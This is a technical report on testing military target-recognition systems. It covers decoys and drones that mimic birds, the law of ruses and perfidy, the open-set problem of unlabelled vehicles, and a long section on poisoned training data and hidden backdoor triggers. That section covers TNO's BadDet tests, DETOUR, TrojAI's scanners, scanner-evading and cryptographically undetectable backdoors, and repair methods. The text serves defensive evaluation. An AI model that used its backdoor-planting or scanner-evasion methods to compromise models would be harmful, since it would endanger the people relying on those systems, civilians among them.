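*Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (Nieberg, 2026) quotes the official release on the event, in which Ornadyne's co-founder Armen Arakelyan says of the O1 drone that people and counter-drone systems "can misclassify it as a bird". The US Air Force wrote in a photo caption that the drone had shown it could imitate a bird's flight to modern radars. A radar can often recognise a small drone by the changes that spinning propellers cause in its echo, but the O1 has no propellers. Many defences also filter out birds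 to avoid false alarms, so a system could detect the O1 without showing it to anyone.

The O1's performance is hard to judge. Antipov (2026), in *Каждая ворона может оказаться вражеским дроном*, notes that the result is known mainly from the company and that the organisers did not disclose the sensors, distances or number of errors. The event is also partly a showcase. Kaneshiro (2026), in *'Game of Drones' highlights Edwards Air Force Base*, describes the July round as a meeting of vendors, officials who approve commercial drones for military purchase, and others to assess new products.

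A proper test would include an ordinary propeller drone of the same size, flown along the same route. If the radars also classified that drone as a bird, the O1's wings would not explain the result. The test would also need real crows. Suppose a recogniser catches 90% of bird-shaped drones and raises a false alarm for 1% of real birds. If 10 such drones and 5,000 birds pass over a base in a month, the guards get 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Only about 15% of the alarms would be for drones, and the opponent would have spent nothing on decoys to cause the rest.

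### Choosing stand-in decoys

Testers rarely have the opponent's own decoys, so they use stand-ins. A stand-in only has to match the real decoy in what the sensor under test can record. The inflatable tank in Scarlet Dragon was adequate for a test using a satellite, but it would be a poor test of a radar if its skin let radio waves through.

TWZ's *These Planes Are Mimicking Enemy Shahed 136 Drones* describes piloted planes that imitate Shaheds in American war games. The developer of one, which received an Air Force prototype contract in 2021, said a pilot could fly any flight profile and change it quickly. Such a plane can test whether a radar crew copes with a Shahed's route and speed, but not whether a camera recognises a Shahed, because the plane has a different shape. *US Air Force looks to acquire target drones* (Peck, 2026) reports that the service also wants target drones that can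 imitate aircraft ranging from stealth fighters to small drones.

Before a trial, testers should measure the stand-in and, if possible, the original with the same sensor from the same range. They also need to prevent accidental clues. If every decoy stands on grass and every real launcher on a road, a recogniser may score well by learning to tell grass from road. Swapping the vehicles' positions halfway through the trial exposes this. Some of the real launchers should be dirty, parked and cold, because a freshly driven launcher is too easy to tell from an inert decoy.

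A recogniser that rejects familiar decoys may have learned their peculiarities, such as a seam in the fabric or the shape of one manufacturer's wheels, without learning what distinguishes a real launcher. It could then mistake a new decoy without the seam for a real launcher. Even 10,000 pictures of one decoy would not solve this, because they all show the same design.

Testers can estimate the loss by holding back one decoy design at a time. With five types of decoy, they train the recogniser on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for each type. Suppose the recogniser accepts as real 5% of decoys of the types it trained on, but 30% of the held-back type. In the example of 20 launchers and 80 decoys, a change of decoy supplier would reduce the share of nominations that are real launchers from 82% to 43%.

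Even this may be optimistic, because the five types come from the testers' own collection, while an opponent can design the next one without the features that gave the last one away. The air war over Ukraine shows how fast designs can change. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine shot down fell. These were faster weapons, not better decoys, but a recogniser trained on the spring's drones would have had the same problem with an unfamiliar design. The O1 needs even less redesign, since Antipov writes that its makers can change its colours, wingspan and outline to suit the local birds.

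### Movement, context and repeated looks

A decoy that matches a real launcher in one image may still differ from it over several hours. A real launcher arrives, warms up, fires, leaves and cools down, while a simple dummy does none of this.

Repeated observation helps only if each look adds new information. In the engine example, the lowest average error after one look was 30%. If a second look gave an independent reading, the best rule would be to accept vehicles that were hot at least once and never cold. This rule would detect 72% of the launchers and accept 20% of the decoys, for an average error of 24%. But a dummy or parked launcher that is cold at noon will probably still be cold a minute later. If every look at a vehicle gives the same reading, the error stays at 30% however many pictures the drone takes.

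Waiting longer may reveal more, because a change in temperature is itself evidence. Suppose 70% of launchers go from cold to hot or back within a day, but only 10% of decoys do. A recogniser that used only this fact would have an average error of 20%, which is better than it would get from two independent looks at the temperature. But a launcher that moves every twenty minutes will be gone long before the day is over.

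Context can also help distinguish a decoy launcher from a real one, which should have wheel tracks leading to it, visits from a reloading vehicle and radio traffic from its crew. To fake these as well, an opponent must spend more money and risk more mistakes. But a careful opponent can do it, as the Red Force did at Zhurihe when it imitated the signatures of whole units. Maurin describes his company's products as firmware and "state machines", programs that move from one condition to another, so presumably they can imitate a unit's activity over time as well as its presence.

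Testers should therefore include decoys that move and change, and score the recogniser after one look, after ten minutes and after several hours. A single score would not show whether the system needs more time than the mission allows. They should also test a real launcher that behaves like a dummy. If the recogniser has learned to dismiss anything that shows no sign of activity, a crew can evade it by keeping the engine cold and the radio silent.

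### Ruses, perfidy and civilian lorries

The law of war permits most of these tricks. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. It also prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading enemies to believe that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with intent to betray that belief. The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Hague Regulations of 1907, which do bind it, forbid killing or wounding treacherously.

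A dummy launcher is a ruse, and so is a drone disguised as a crow, because enemies owe a crow no legal protection. Soldiers commit perfidy if they raise their hands to a drone as if surrendering and then shoot the troops who come to collect them.

A launcher disguised as a timber lorry is a harder case. If its crew uses the disguise to get close to enemy soldiers and kill them, there is a strong argument that this is perfidy. If the crew only drives past a drone and escapes, the deception has not killed, injured or captured anyone, so the ban in Article 37 does not seem to apply. Other rules still require combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing for one, and require each side to take feasible precautions to protect the civilians under its control.

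The treaty's wording also assumes an adversary who can believe something, so it is hard to apply if software dismisses the lorry before any person sees it. The Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of cyber warfare, discusses a similar case, in which malware reaches a commander's pacemaker disguised as a message from a medical source. Most of the lawyers involved considered this perfidy even though it deceived only a computer. The others thought that perfidy must betray the confidence of a person.

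A false civilian signature endangers real civilians, whatever its legal status, and the limit on separating look-alikes can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose 10 launchers travel among 1,000 timber lorries and look exactly like them. TV is then 0, so the recogniser must nominate the same share of both as targets. An army trying to hit 5 launchers would, on average, also have to strike 500 lorries.

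The law does not allow that. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target and, in case of doubt, must presume that an object normally used by civilians is not in military use. These duties still apply when the enemy disguises its weapons. But a crew that has lost friends to a launcher disguised as a lorry may feel little doubt that the next lorry is a launcher too.

If developers retrain the recogniser to catch more disguises, testers can measure the added risk to civilian vehicles by including real timber lorries in the same trial, some loaded and some empty, with a few parked at the edge of the wood where a launcher would hide. For each threshold, they can report the share of disguised launchers found and the share of civilian lorries wrongly nominated as targets. If a trial has 10 disguised launchers and 1,000 lorries, and retraining raises the share of launchers found from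 40% to 60% and the share of lorries nominated from 1% to 3%, the recogniser will find 2 more launchers and put 20 more lorries on the target list. Testers need a separate test to check whether the system recognises a red cross on a vehicle's roof.

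## Can testing find poisoned training data or a hidden trigger?

Retraining a recogniser on battlefield pictures can teach it to recognise the latest disguise, but it also gives the opponent a chance to poison the model. An opponent may also reach the training data, or the model itself, through a supplier. Testing can catch crude poisoning, because corrupting a large share of the data often damages ordinary performance too. It also finds many backdoors of types testers have already studied, but it cannot show that a model has none. Protection therefore depends heavily on knowing where the data and the model came from.

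### Wrong labels, clean labels and backdoors

Adding launcher pictures labelled "civilian lorry" to the training data is wrong-label poisoning. With enough of them, the model starts to misclassify launchers in general as lorries, and an ordinary test on correctly labelled launchers will show the errors.

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, but the attacker slightly alters the pictures or influences which ones the developers collect. If nearly every lorry in the collection has a white stripe, the model may learn that a stripe means "lorry". Checking the labels will not reveal this.

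Either method can produce a backdoor, and the trigger that activates it can be very selective. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA that built thousands of backdoored models to see whether anyone could find them. Some triggers worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture or only in one colour. Others tinted the whole picture. In object detectors, a trigger could add, delete or move a bounding box, or change its class.

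### Four ways in

| Route | What the attacker can change | What the army can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Pictures, and any labels that come with them | All the data |
| Pretrained model | Everything about its training | Often only the finished model |
| Contractor or insider | Data, labels, code or the finished model | Whatever the contract and the records allow |
| Scene staged for the army's cameras | Only what the cameras see | All the data, but the pictures are genuine |

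Large public datasets are often stored across many web servers. Reese and colleagues describe a 2023 conference talk in which Will Pearce pointed out that some of the servers' web addresses expire. An attacker could buy an expired address and replace the pictures stored there, and developers who still trusted the address would download the replacements.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that developing military recognisers without pretrained models or public data is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. A contractor's staff can do as much harm as an outside supplier, and with less effort, because they already have access. Reese and colleagues cite a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training.

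The TNO researchers also suggest that an adversary could attach patterns to vehicles or buildings that it expects the defender to record. The defender's analysts would then write the labels. If they label the scene correctly, this is clean-label poisoning. It becomes wrong-label poisoning only if the scene also fools the analysts, for example when they label a decoy as a real launcher because nobody inspected it on the ground.

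Reese and colleagues know of no hidden trigger in a deployed system, and TrojAI's scanners found no coordinated attack among models in public repositories. This is only mildly reassuring, because the scanners could have missed a backdoor.

### Why a clean test misses a backdoor

Developers normally judge a model on held-out data, which are pictures they did not use for training. If a share q of those pictures contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is:

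Measured accuracy = (1 − q) × A + q × B

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on pictures without the trigger and 5% accurate on pictures with it, and one test picture in 10,000 happens to contain the trigger. The measured accuracy is 94.99%, and no tester would notice the difference. If no test picture contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is 95%.

The attacker also wants the model to be accurate on clean data. Training reduces the model's total error on clean and poisoned pictures, and the model can do well on both by giving the attacker's chosen answer only when the trigger is present. If the held-out pictures come from the same poisoned collection, the test may count some of the model's wrong answers as right. Testers should take at least some test pictures from a separate source and label them independently.

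Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A pattern of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, has 2^100 versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tested a billion versions a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all, and those are only the patterns of one size, in one position and in two colours.

The count exaggerates the difficulty, because patterns close to the trigger usually activate a backdoor too. If this one still worked with up to ten squares wrong, about 1.9 × 10^13 patterns would activate it, and a random search at a billion pictures a second would take about two years on average. But no recogniser can process pictures that fast, and an attacker can train the model to ignore patterns that don't match exactly. Practical methods therefore need clues about where to look, which they can get from the training pictures or the model.

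### How much poison did TNO's attack need?

Liezenga and colleagues provide rare public evidence on military vehicles. They built the MilCivVeh dataset from public pictures. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.

The TNO team adapted an attack called BadDet, which adds a patch to some of the training images and changes the label of every object in them to one target class, here "military truck". The trained detector should then label every object a military truck when the patch appears in an image. The original attack used a solid patch, but the team blended theirs into the image at 80% strength, partly to imitate changes in light. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, on two versions of the detector YOLO.

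The table gives the lowest and highest results across the nine sizes. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and the team measured it on clean images.

| Detector and share of images poisoned | F1 on clean images (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, none | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3, 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9 |
| YOLOv3, 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2 |
| YOLOv10, none | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10, 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0 |
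| YOLOv10, 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4 |
| YOLOv10, 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5 |

When 20% of the images were poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. Its success rate passed 50% only once, with 40% poisoned, and the detector then did so much worse on clean images that its developers would probably have noticed. Success did not rise or fall consistently with patch size, so an attacker would have had to find a good combination by trial and error.

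Even these success rates probably overstate what the patch did. The detectors also misclassified many objects as military trucks in images with no patch, often at a similar or higher rate. The study counts a success whenever a detector wrongly assigns a patched sample to the target class, even if it would have made the same mistake without the patch. Leaving out those mistakes might reduce some success rates to almost zero. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors. If so, the attack was mainly ordinary wrong-label poisoning, with at best a weak backdoor.

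The finding that an attacker must poison a substantial share of the images to succeed therefore applies to one attack on a small dataset. Most of the images show vehicles that look large from ground level, whereas a drone would see them from above, where they look smaller. The team added every patch in software. On two larger public datasets, the original BadDet attack had reached success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% with 30% of the images poisoned. Liezenga and colleagues note that clean-label attacks on simpler image classifiers need far less poisoned data, and warn that such attacks would be a much greater risk if someone adapted them to detectors.

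### Does DETOUR weaken that finding?

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) describe a much more effective backdoor. Their trigger is an ordinary mug, which they photographed from several angles. During training, they pasted it into pictures at different sizes and positions so that the detector would respond to the mug wherever it appeared. They used DETR, a transformer-based detector, and COCO, a public collection with about 118,000 training pictures of everyday scenes.

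Across six kinds of attack, the mug worked 94% of the time in its standard position and 91% on average across the whole picture. BadNets, an older attack, worked as often in the standard position but only 21% of the time across the picture. The mug backdoor lowered the detector's mean average precision on clean pictures by only about two points.

In DETOUR, Liu and colleagues poisoned 30% of the pictures for attacks that change an object's class and 70% for attacks that make objects disappear. These shares are at least as high as TNO's, so DETOUR does not show that a small amount of poison is enough.

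One of the six attacks weakens the argument that such heavy poisoning would be easy to notice. It has the same aim as TNO's attack, to turn every object into one class, and uses the same 30% share of poisoned data. It succeeded 85% of the time and lowered precision by two points, while TNO's attack succeeded 17% to 39% of the time and lowered the F1 of its YOLO detectors by 8 to 17 points. The scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

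Dataset size may explain part of it, since 30% of COCO is about 35,000 pictures and 30% of MilCivVeh is fewer than 440. Trigger strength may matter too. When Liu and colleagues tried very faint triggers, the detector failed to learn them and instead associated ordinary features with the target class, which ruined its accuracy on clean pictures. TNO's small, blended patches may have had the same effect.

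The two studies also assume different attackers. In TNO's scenario, someone slips pictures into a dataset that the defender could inspect. In DETOUR, a malicious supplier trains the model and publishes it. Such a supplier can poison 70% of the training data with little risk, because an army that downloads the pretrained detector never sees that data.

Neither study shows that the trigger would work in the field. The mug is a real object, but Liu and colleagues pasted its picture into existing photographs, so their test did not include the loss of detail that occurs when a camera records a pattern from a distance.

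### Inspecting the pictures

An army that has the training data can start by looking at a random sample. If a share p of the pictures is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is:

Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20% of the pictures are poisoned, as in the TNO study, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned picture. If one in a thousand is poisoned, the inspector needs a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The inspector also has to recognise the poisoned picture, which is easy if a tank is labelled "truck" but may be impossible if the label is right.

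AutoDetect, software developed by Liezenga and colleagues, can check every picture using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in each 25-by-25-pixel square and flags the picture if the largest error is unusually high compared with clean pictures.

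The researchers compared it with other methods using AUC, the chance that a method rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. VOC2007 is another public collection of everyday photographs.

| Method | MilCivVeh | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| TRACE | – | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| PAD | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
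| PaDiM | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

TRACE looks for odd behaviour in a trained detector, and its scores come from its developers' tests. PAD normally locates and removes patches. It was so slow that the TNO team ran it on only a tenth of the COCO pictures and a quarter of those in VOC2007. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where it looks for defects in nearly identical products. Three other factory-inspection methods did no better than guessing on COCO, probably because street scenes and landscapes vary far more than factory products.

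AutoDetect's AUC on COCO fell with patch size, to 0.80 for patches 20 pixels wide, 0.53 for 15 pixels and 0.50 for 10 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model effectively, but in their own tests the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate against YOLOv10 with 30% of the data poisoned (39.4%). The wrong labels may have caused that result, but that possibility is a poor reason to ignore small patches. They do not expect AutoDetect to find poisoning that involves no patch.

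Half of the test pictures were poisoned, which also made detection look easier than it would be with a smaller share. Suppose a collection of 100,000 pictures contains 100 poisoned ones, and a method catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. It will flag 90 poisoned pictures and about 5,000 clean ones. Discarding all of them might be acceptable, unless the clean ones are the only pictures of some rare vehicle. The most useful test would be to remove the flagged pictures, retrain the detector and see whether the attack still works, but Liezenga and colleagues left that to future work.

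### Reconstructing the trigger

A buyer who receives only a finished model has no training images to inspect. TrojAI focused on this case. Between 2020 and 2024, the American standards institute NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted software to scan for backdoors, and NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen.

The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class c, the scanner looks for a small patch t that makes the model output c:

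t* = arg min { E[L(f(x + t), c)] + λ × size(t) }

Here x is a clean picture, x + t is the same picture with the patch pasted in, and f is the model. L measures how far the model's output is from c, E averages this over many pictures, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. Suppose the model needs a patch of 400 pixels to label a launcher as a "bus" and 380 to label it as a "tank", but only 25 to label it as a "civilian lorry". The last figure suggests that someone has built a hidden trigger into the model.

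This search takes much longer on an object detector, because the scanner has to consider many possible boxes as well as pairs of classes. According to Reese and colleagues, older scanners took an average of 50 hours per detector. A team led by Purdue University developed a scanner called ODSCAN that takes a few hundred seconds, mainly because it drops unpromising boxes and classes early. On 594 detectors, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification. The Purdue team's best AUC was 0.96 in the 2022 object detection round and 0.93 in the 2023 round, which used more varied models and data.

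The same search also finds adversarial patches, which exist in clean models too. ODSCAN reports that such patches could succeed more than 50% of the time, while its reconstructions of real triggers often reached only 50% to 70%. Because the two ranges overlap, some clean models appear to have a hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and trace them to accidental shortcuts in the training data, such as cows that always stand on grass. The difference between natural and planted weaknesses may not matter much to an army, since an opponent could exploit either kind, but it matters more to a supplier accused of sabotage.

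### Inspecting the weights

The other main approach, weight analysis, compares statistics of the model's weights (its internal numbers) with those of models already known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but it works best on small models and needs a reference set of similar models. An army with a single custom-made recogniser may have nothing to compare it with.

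Scanners of both kinds tended to overfit to the models their developers had tuned them on. One team's scanner did well in the fourth round of image classification but poorly on models from the second and third rounds, although the task was the same. Many scanners were also sensitive to details such as how long the model had trained. A high TrojAI score is therefore good evidence that a scanner can find backdoors built the way TrojAI built them, but weaker evidence that it can find an opponent's.

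An opponent can also design a backdoor to evade the scanner. A TrojAI team built one that evaded trigger inversion by changing how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger. A backdoor that works only some of the time may also be harder to find. In one round on language models, four scanners had perfect scores on the standard test models, whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In another language-model round, less reliable triggers barely lowered the scanners' scores. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for object detectors. It would be useful because an opponent with 20 launchers might accept a trigger that hides only half of them.

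### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will not solve the problem in general. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious developer can build backdoors that no efficient test will find, if standard assumptions of cryptography hold. "Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. For every efficient test T:

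| Pr[T reports a backdoor in the backdoored model] − Pr[T reports a backdoor in the clean model] | ≤ ε

The number ε is too small to matter in practice. A test can still flag a tampered model, but it will flag clean models just as often.

Their first result concerns a tester with black-box access who can try any input. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The developer adds a hidden check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the tester would have to forge a signature. The method works for any model, but a tester who could read the code might find the check.

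The second result covers white-box access, in which the tester has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The proof applies only to certain methods that learn from "random features". These methods transform the input with fixed random numbers and train only the later steps. The attacker can use exactly the training data and algorithm the customer prescribed and tamper only with the random numbers. Detectors such as YOLO and DETR do not learn this way, so the theorem does not show that a backdoor in them can be hidden from someone who has the weights.

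The signature backdoor also suits an attacker who can alter the image file on its way to the recogniser better than it suits a launcher crew trying to fool a passing drone. A signature becomes invalid if a single bit changes, and the crew cannot control every bit that the drone's camera records. The theorem therefore rules out a test that finds every backdoor, but it does not rule out tests that find triggers robust enough to work on a muddy vehicle.

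Both proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions that are widely accepted but unproven. The black-box result holds as long as some secure signature scheme exists. Breaking one scheme would not refute it, since the developer could switch to another.

### Provenance and retraining

The theorem concerns a finished model from a developer the customer cannot trust. An army that trains the model itself, on data it trusts, can remove a backdoor without detecting it. In the white-box construction, the backdoor depends entirely on the developer's choice of random numbers, so the customer could remove it by retraining the model with new random numbers.

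Developers need provenance records, which state who took each picture, when and with what sensor, who labelled it, and what has happened to it since. A record can include a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developers stored the fingerprints when they first checked a dataset, they can compare them with later downloads and notice if someone has taken over an expired web address and swapped the pictures hosted there. If they later learn that a contractor was hostile, they can use the records to find which pictures to remove before they retrain the model.

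The records have to cover the pretrained model as well. Reese and colleagues note that the backdoors in the original BadNets study survived when developers adapted the infected model to a new task. A few weeks of further training on trusted pictures may therefore leave a backdoor in place, and training from scratch may need more trusted pictures than the army has.

Repairing the model is the cheaper alternative. A method called selective amnesia first retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels, until it has forgotten both its real task and the backdoor, and then teaches it the real task again from a small set of correctly labelled pictures. TrojAI scored repairs by "fidelity":

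Fidelity = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀ × (A₁ / A₀)

S₀ and S₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies on clean data. If a repair cuts attack success from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 95% to 85.5%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

In a TrojAI round on image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights left the attack working 24% of the time and cut the accuracy of models that never had a backdoor to 51%. A more complex method, which corrects the model's internal values as it processes each image, left attack success at 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Its developers trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and an army would rarely have such a collection for its own recogniser. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current repair can guarantee complete removal of a backdoor.

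Provenance records also do little against staged scenes. If an opponent parks striped lorries where a drone will film them, the record will correctly list the army's own drone as the source and its own analysts as the labellers. Testers can still use the record to find pictures of ground that the opponent controlled. They can train one version of the recogniser with those pictures and one without, run both on new footage, and examine every vehicle that the two versions classify differently. Testers don't need to know the trigger in advance, but it has to appear somewhere in the new footage.

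## What does the system do with an object it has no label for?

Even with clean training data and no backdoor, a recogniser will encounter vehicles that are missing from its list of classes. Unless its developers prepared for this, it will either assign such a vehicle to one of the listed classes or ignore it. Developers can add an "unknown" answer, but in published tests, recognisers with this option have either failed to flag most unfamiliar objects or lost many correct answers on familiar ones. Testers therefore also need to find out what the list leaves out.

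### How a water tanker becomes a launcher

Suppose a recogniser's label space has three classes: tank, launcher and military lorry. A civilian water tanker drives past. With its long chassis and the cylinder on its back, it looks more like a launcher than like anything else on the list, and the network gives the three classes raw scores of 2, 4 and 1. Most classifiers then apply a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

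Softmax value of a class = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

| Class | Raw score | e^(score) | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| Launcher | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
| Military lorry | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

The recogniser reports a launcher with 84% confidence, enough to pass a threshold of 80%. But softmax, the formula behind that figure, has only divided 100% among three wrong answers. *OSAD* (Xiao, Li and Wang, 2024), a study of aircraft in radar images, points out that softmax leaves no probability for anything outside the list.

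Softmax also throws away information that might have helped. If the raw scores were −3, −1 and −4, the tanker would resemble all three classes much less, but the differences between the scores would be the same, so the softmax values would still be 11%, 84% and 4%. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tried replacing softmax with the sigmoid function, which treats each class separately:

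Sigmoid value of a class = 1 / (1 + e^(−its score))

For scores of −3, −1 and −4, the sigmoid gives 5%, 27% and 2%, so the recogniser could reject all three classes. But for the original scores, it gives "launcher" 98%. The sigmoid helps only if the network gives unfamiliar objects low raw scores.

Often the system gives the object one of the labels it already has. *Managing the unknown*, a survey by Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), explains that an ordinary classifier divides every possible input among the known classes, including inputs that look nothing like the training examples. For example, a classifier that measures only length, trained on lorries of 6 to 8 metres and launchers of 11 to 13 metres, might draw the line between them at 9.5 metres. It would then label a 30-metre railway carriage a launcher, with high confidence because the carriage's length is so far from the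 line.

### Objects treated as background

A detector can also overlook an unknown object entirely, because it first has to decide which parts of a picture contain objects. Training pictures contain many things that nobody labelled, and training penalises the detector for drawing boxes around them. If unlabelled water tankers stood in the background of the launcher pictures, the detector has learned to ignore water tankers. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, argue that overlooking an unknown object can be as dangerous as misclassifying it.

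Raising the threshold can turn a wrong label into a missed object. At 0.8 the tanker appears on the screen as a launcher, and at 0.9 it doesn't appear at all. An analyst doesn't learn at either setting that an unfamiliar object is on the road.

An opponent can use both errors. If the recogniser ignores a certain type of farm vehicle, the opponent can move missiles in one. If it reports water tankers as launchers, a few old tankers will serve as decoys without any disguise. The opponent can find these errors without a copy of the model by watching which of its vehicles come under attack. Civilians who drive water tankers are in danger even if the opponent never notices the error.

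When testers drive a vehicle the recogniser has no label for across the range, they should record whether the recogniser ignored it or gave it a class, which class it gave, and how the result changed with the threshold.

### The price of an "unknown" answer

In open-set recognition, the system can answer "unknown" instead of choosing a known class. It scores how familiar an object looks and answers "unknown" if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the highest softmax value, but Barcina-Blanco and colleagues report that this works poorly because neural networks are often very confident about objects of unknown classes. Other methods compare the object with a typical example of each known class, or train the system on artificial "unknown" pictures.

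Many of them are designed to shrink the region that each class occupies. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues describe a measure called open-space risk, the share of a class's region that lies far from any training example. If the classifier that measures length accepts everything from 9.5 to 30 metres as a launcher, its region is 20.5 metres wide, but the training launchers cover only 2 metres of it. The open-space risk is 18.5/20.5, or about 90%. Restricting launchers to between 10 and 14 metres cuts the risk to 2/4, or 50%, and excludes the railway carriage. However, the classifier then rejects a real launcher 14.5 metres long and still accepts a 12-metre water tanker.

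In every open-set system, a stricter threshold rejects more unknown objects but also more real targets. Researchers use two measures to compare systems without choosing a threshold.

The first is AUROC, the measure TNO used for poisoned pictures. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen known object gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Suppose three known vehicles score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The known vehicle has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

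The open-set classification rate (OSCR) also measures whether the recogniser labels known objects correctly, which AUROC does not measure. For each threshold, testers plot the share of known objects that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown objects it wrongly accepts. OSCR is the area under that curve. In the example, if the recogniser gives the wrong class to the vehicle that scored 0.8, the two pairs with that vehicle no longer count towards the score, and OSCR is 3/6, or 50%. A system can therefore have a good AUROC and a poor OSCR if it separates known objects from unknown ones but confuses the known objects with one another.

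### Withheld vehicles and aircraft

Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) believed their paper, *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, was the first to apply open-set recognition to military targets. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army's research laboratory, used visible-light and thermal pictures of eight types of vehicle, from pickups to T-72 tanks. They trained their system on five types chosen at random, withheld the other three, and repeated this with different choices. The system first picks the nearest known class. A second classifier, trained for that class alone, then checks whether the vehicle belongs to it.

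The accuracy figures below are for six possible answers: the five known types and "unknown".

| Range | AUROC, visible | AUROC, thermal | Accuracy, visible | Accuracy, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 98.6% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 88.6% |
| 3,000 m | 92.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 83.3% |

These are good results, though they get worse with distance. At 3,000 metres, the AUROC was 92% and about one answer in five was wrong. The new method also barely improved AUROC over a plain softmax threshold. On visible-light pictures from all ranges combined, it scored 94.9%, against 94.7% for the threshold, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Its accuracy was about five points higher.

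The test was easier than real use in one important respect, because Safaei and colleagues cut each vehicle out of its picture using boxes supplied with the dataset. The system never had to find the vehicles, so it could mislabel a withheld one but could not miss it.

Xiao and colleagues tested detection in satellite radar images of airfields with eight types of aircraft. They trained on five types and added up to three others to the test. In every test, Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, had an average precision of zero on the types it hadn't been trained on. It has no "unknown" label, so it either missed those aircraft or labeled them as a known type.

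Their own detector learns to find objects by position and shape instead of class. It then compares each object with the average of each listed type and labels it "unknown" if it is far from all of them. Its average precision for unlisted types was 12% in the test with three of them, and at most 18% in any test. For listed types, it stayed above 94%. In the test with the most unfamiliar images, it assigned a listed type to 64 unlisted aircraft, compared with 108 for Faster R-CNN.

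Average precision rose from 9% to 18% as Xiao and colleagues added more unlisted aircraft, and they take this as a sign that the detector adapts well. But precision also depends on how common the objects are, so the rise may simply reflect the larger number of unlisted aircraft.

### Near and far unknowns

*FindMeIfYouCan* measures how much it matters whether an unknown object resembles a known one. Montoya and colleagues, most of them at the French research organisation CEA, trained several detectors, each on one of two public datasets. One dataset has 20 everyday classes, such as dogs, horses and televisions, and the other contains road scenes. They showed the detectors objects they had not been trained to recognise, and grouped these by how closely they resembled the training objects. For a detector trained on dogs and horses, foxes and zebras are "near" unknowns. The "farther" group held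 everyday objects that have little in common with the road scenes.

The detectors found and correctly marked about 14% of the near unknowns. Among the farther unknowns, methods using the detector's final scores found about 3%, and methods using its internal features found about 9%. The detectors were more likely to assign a known class to near unknowns and to miss farther ones entirely.

If the same holds for military recognisers, they will often give a new model of launcher some label, perhaps even a useful one, but may produce no output for a ground robot that resembles nothing on their list of labels. Nobody has published this comparison for military vehicles, and the everyday pictures differ from a drone's view in many ways, so the percentages may not apply.

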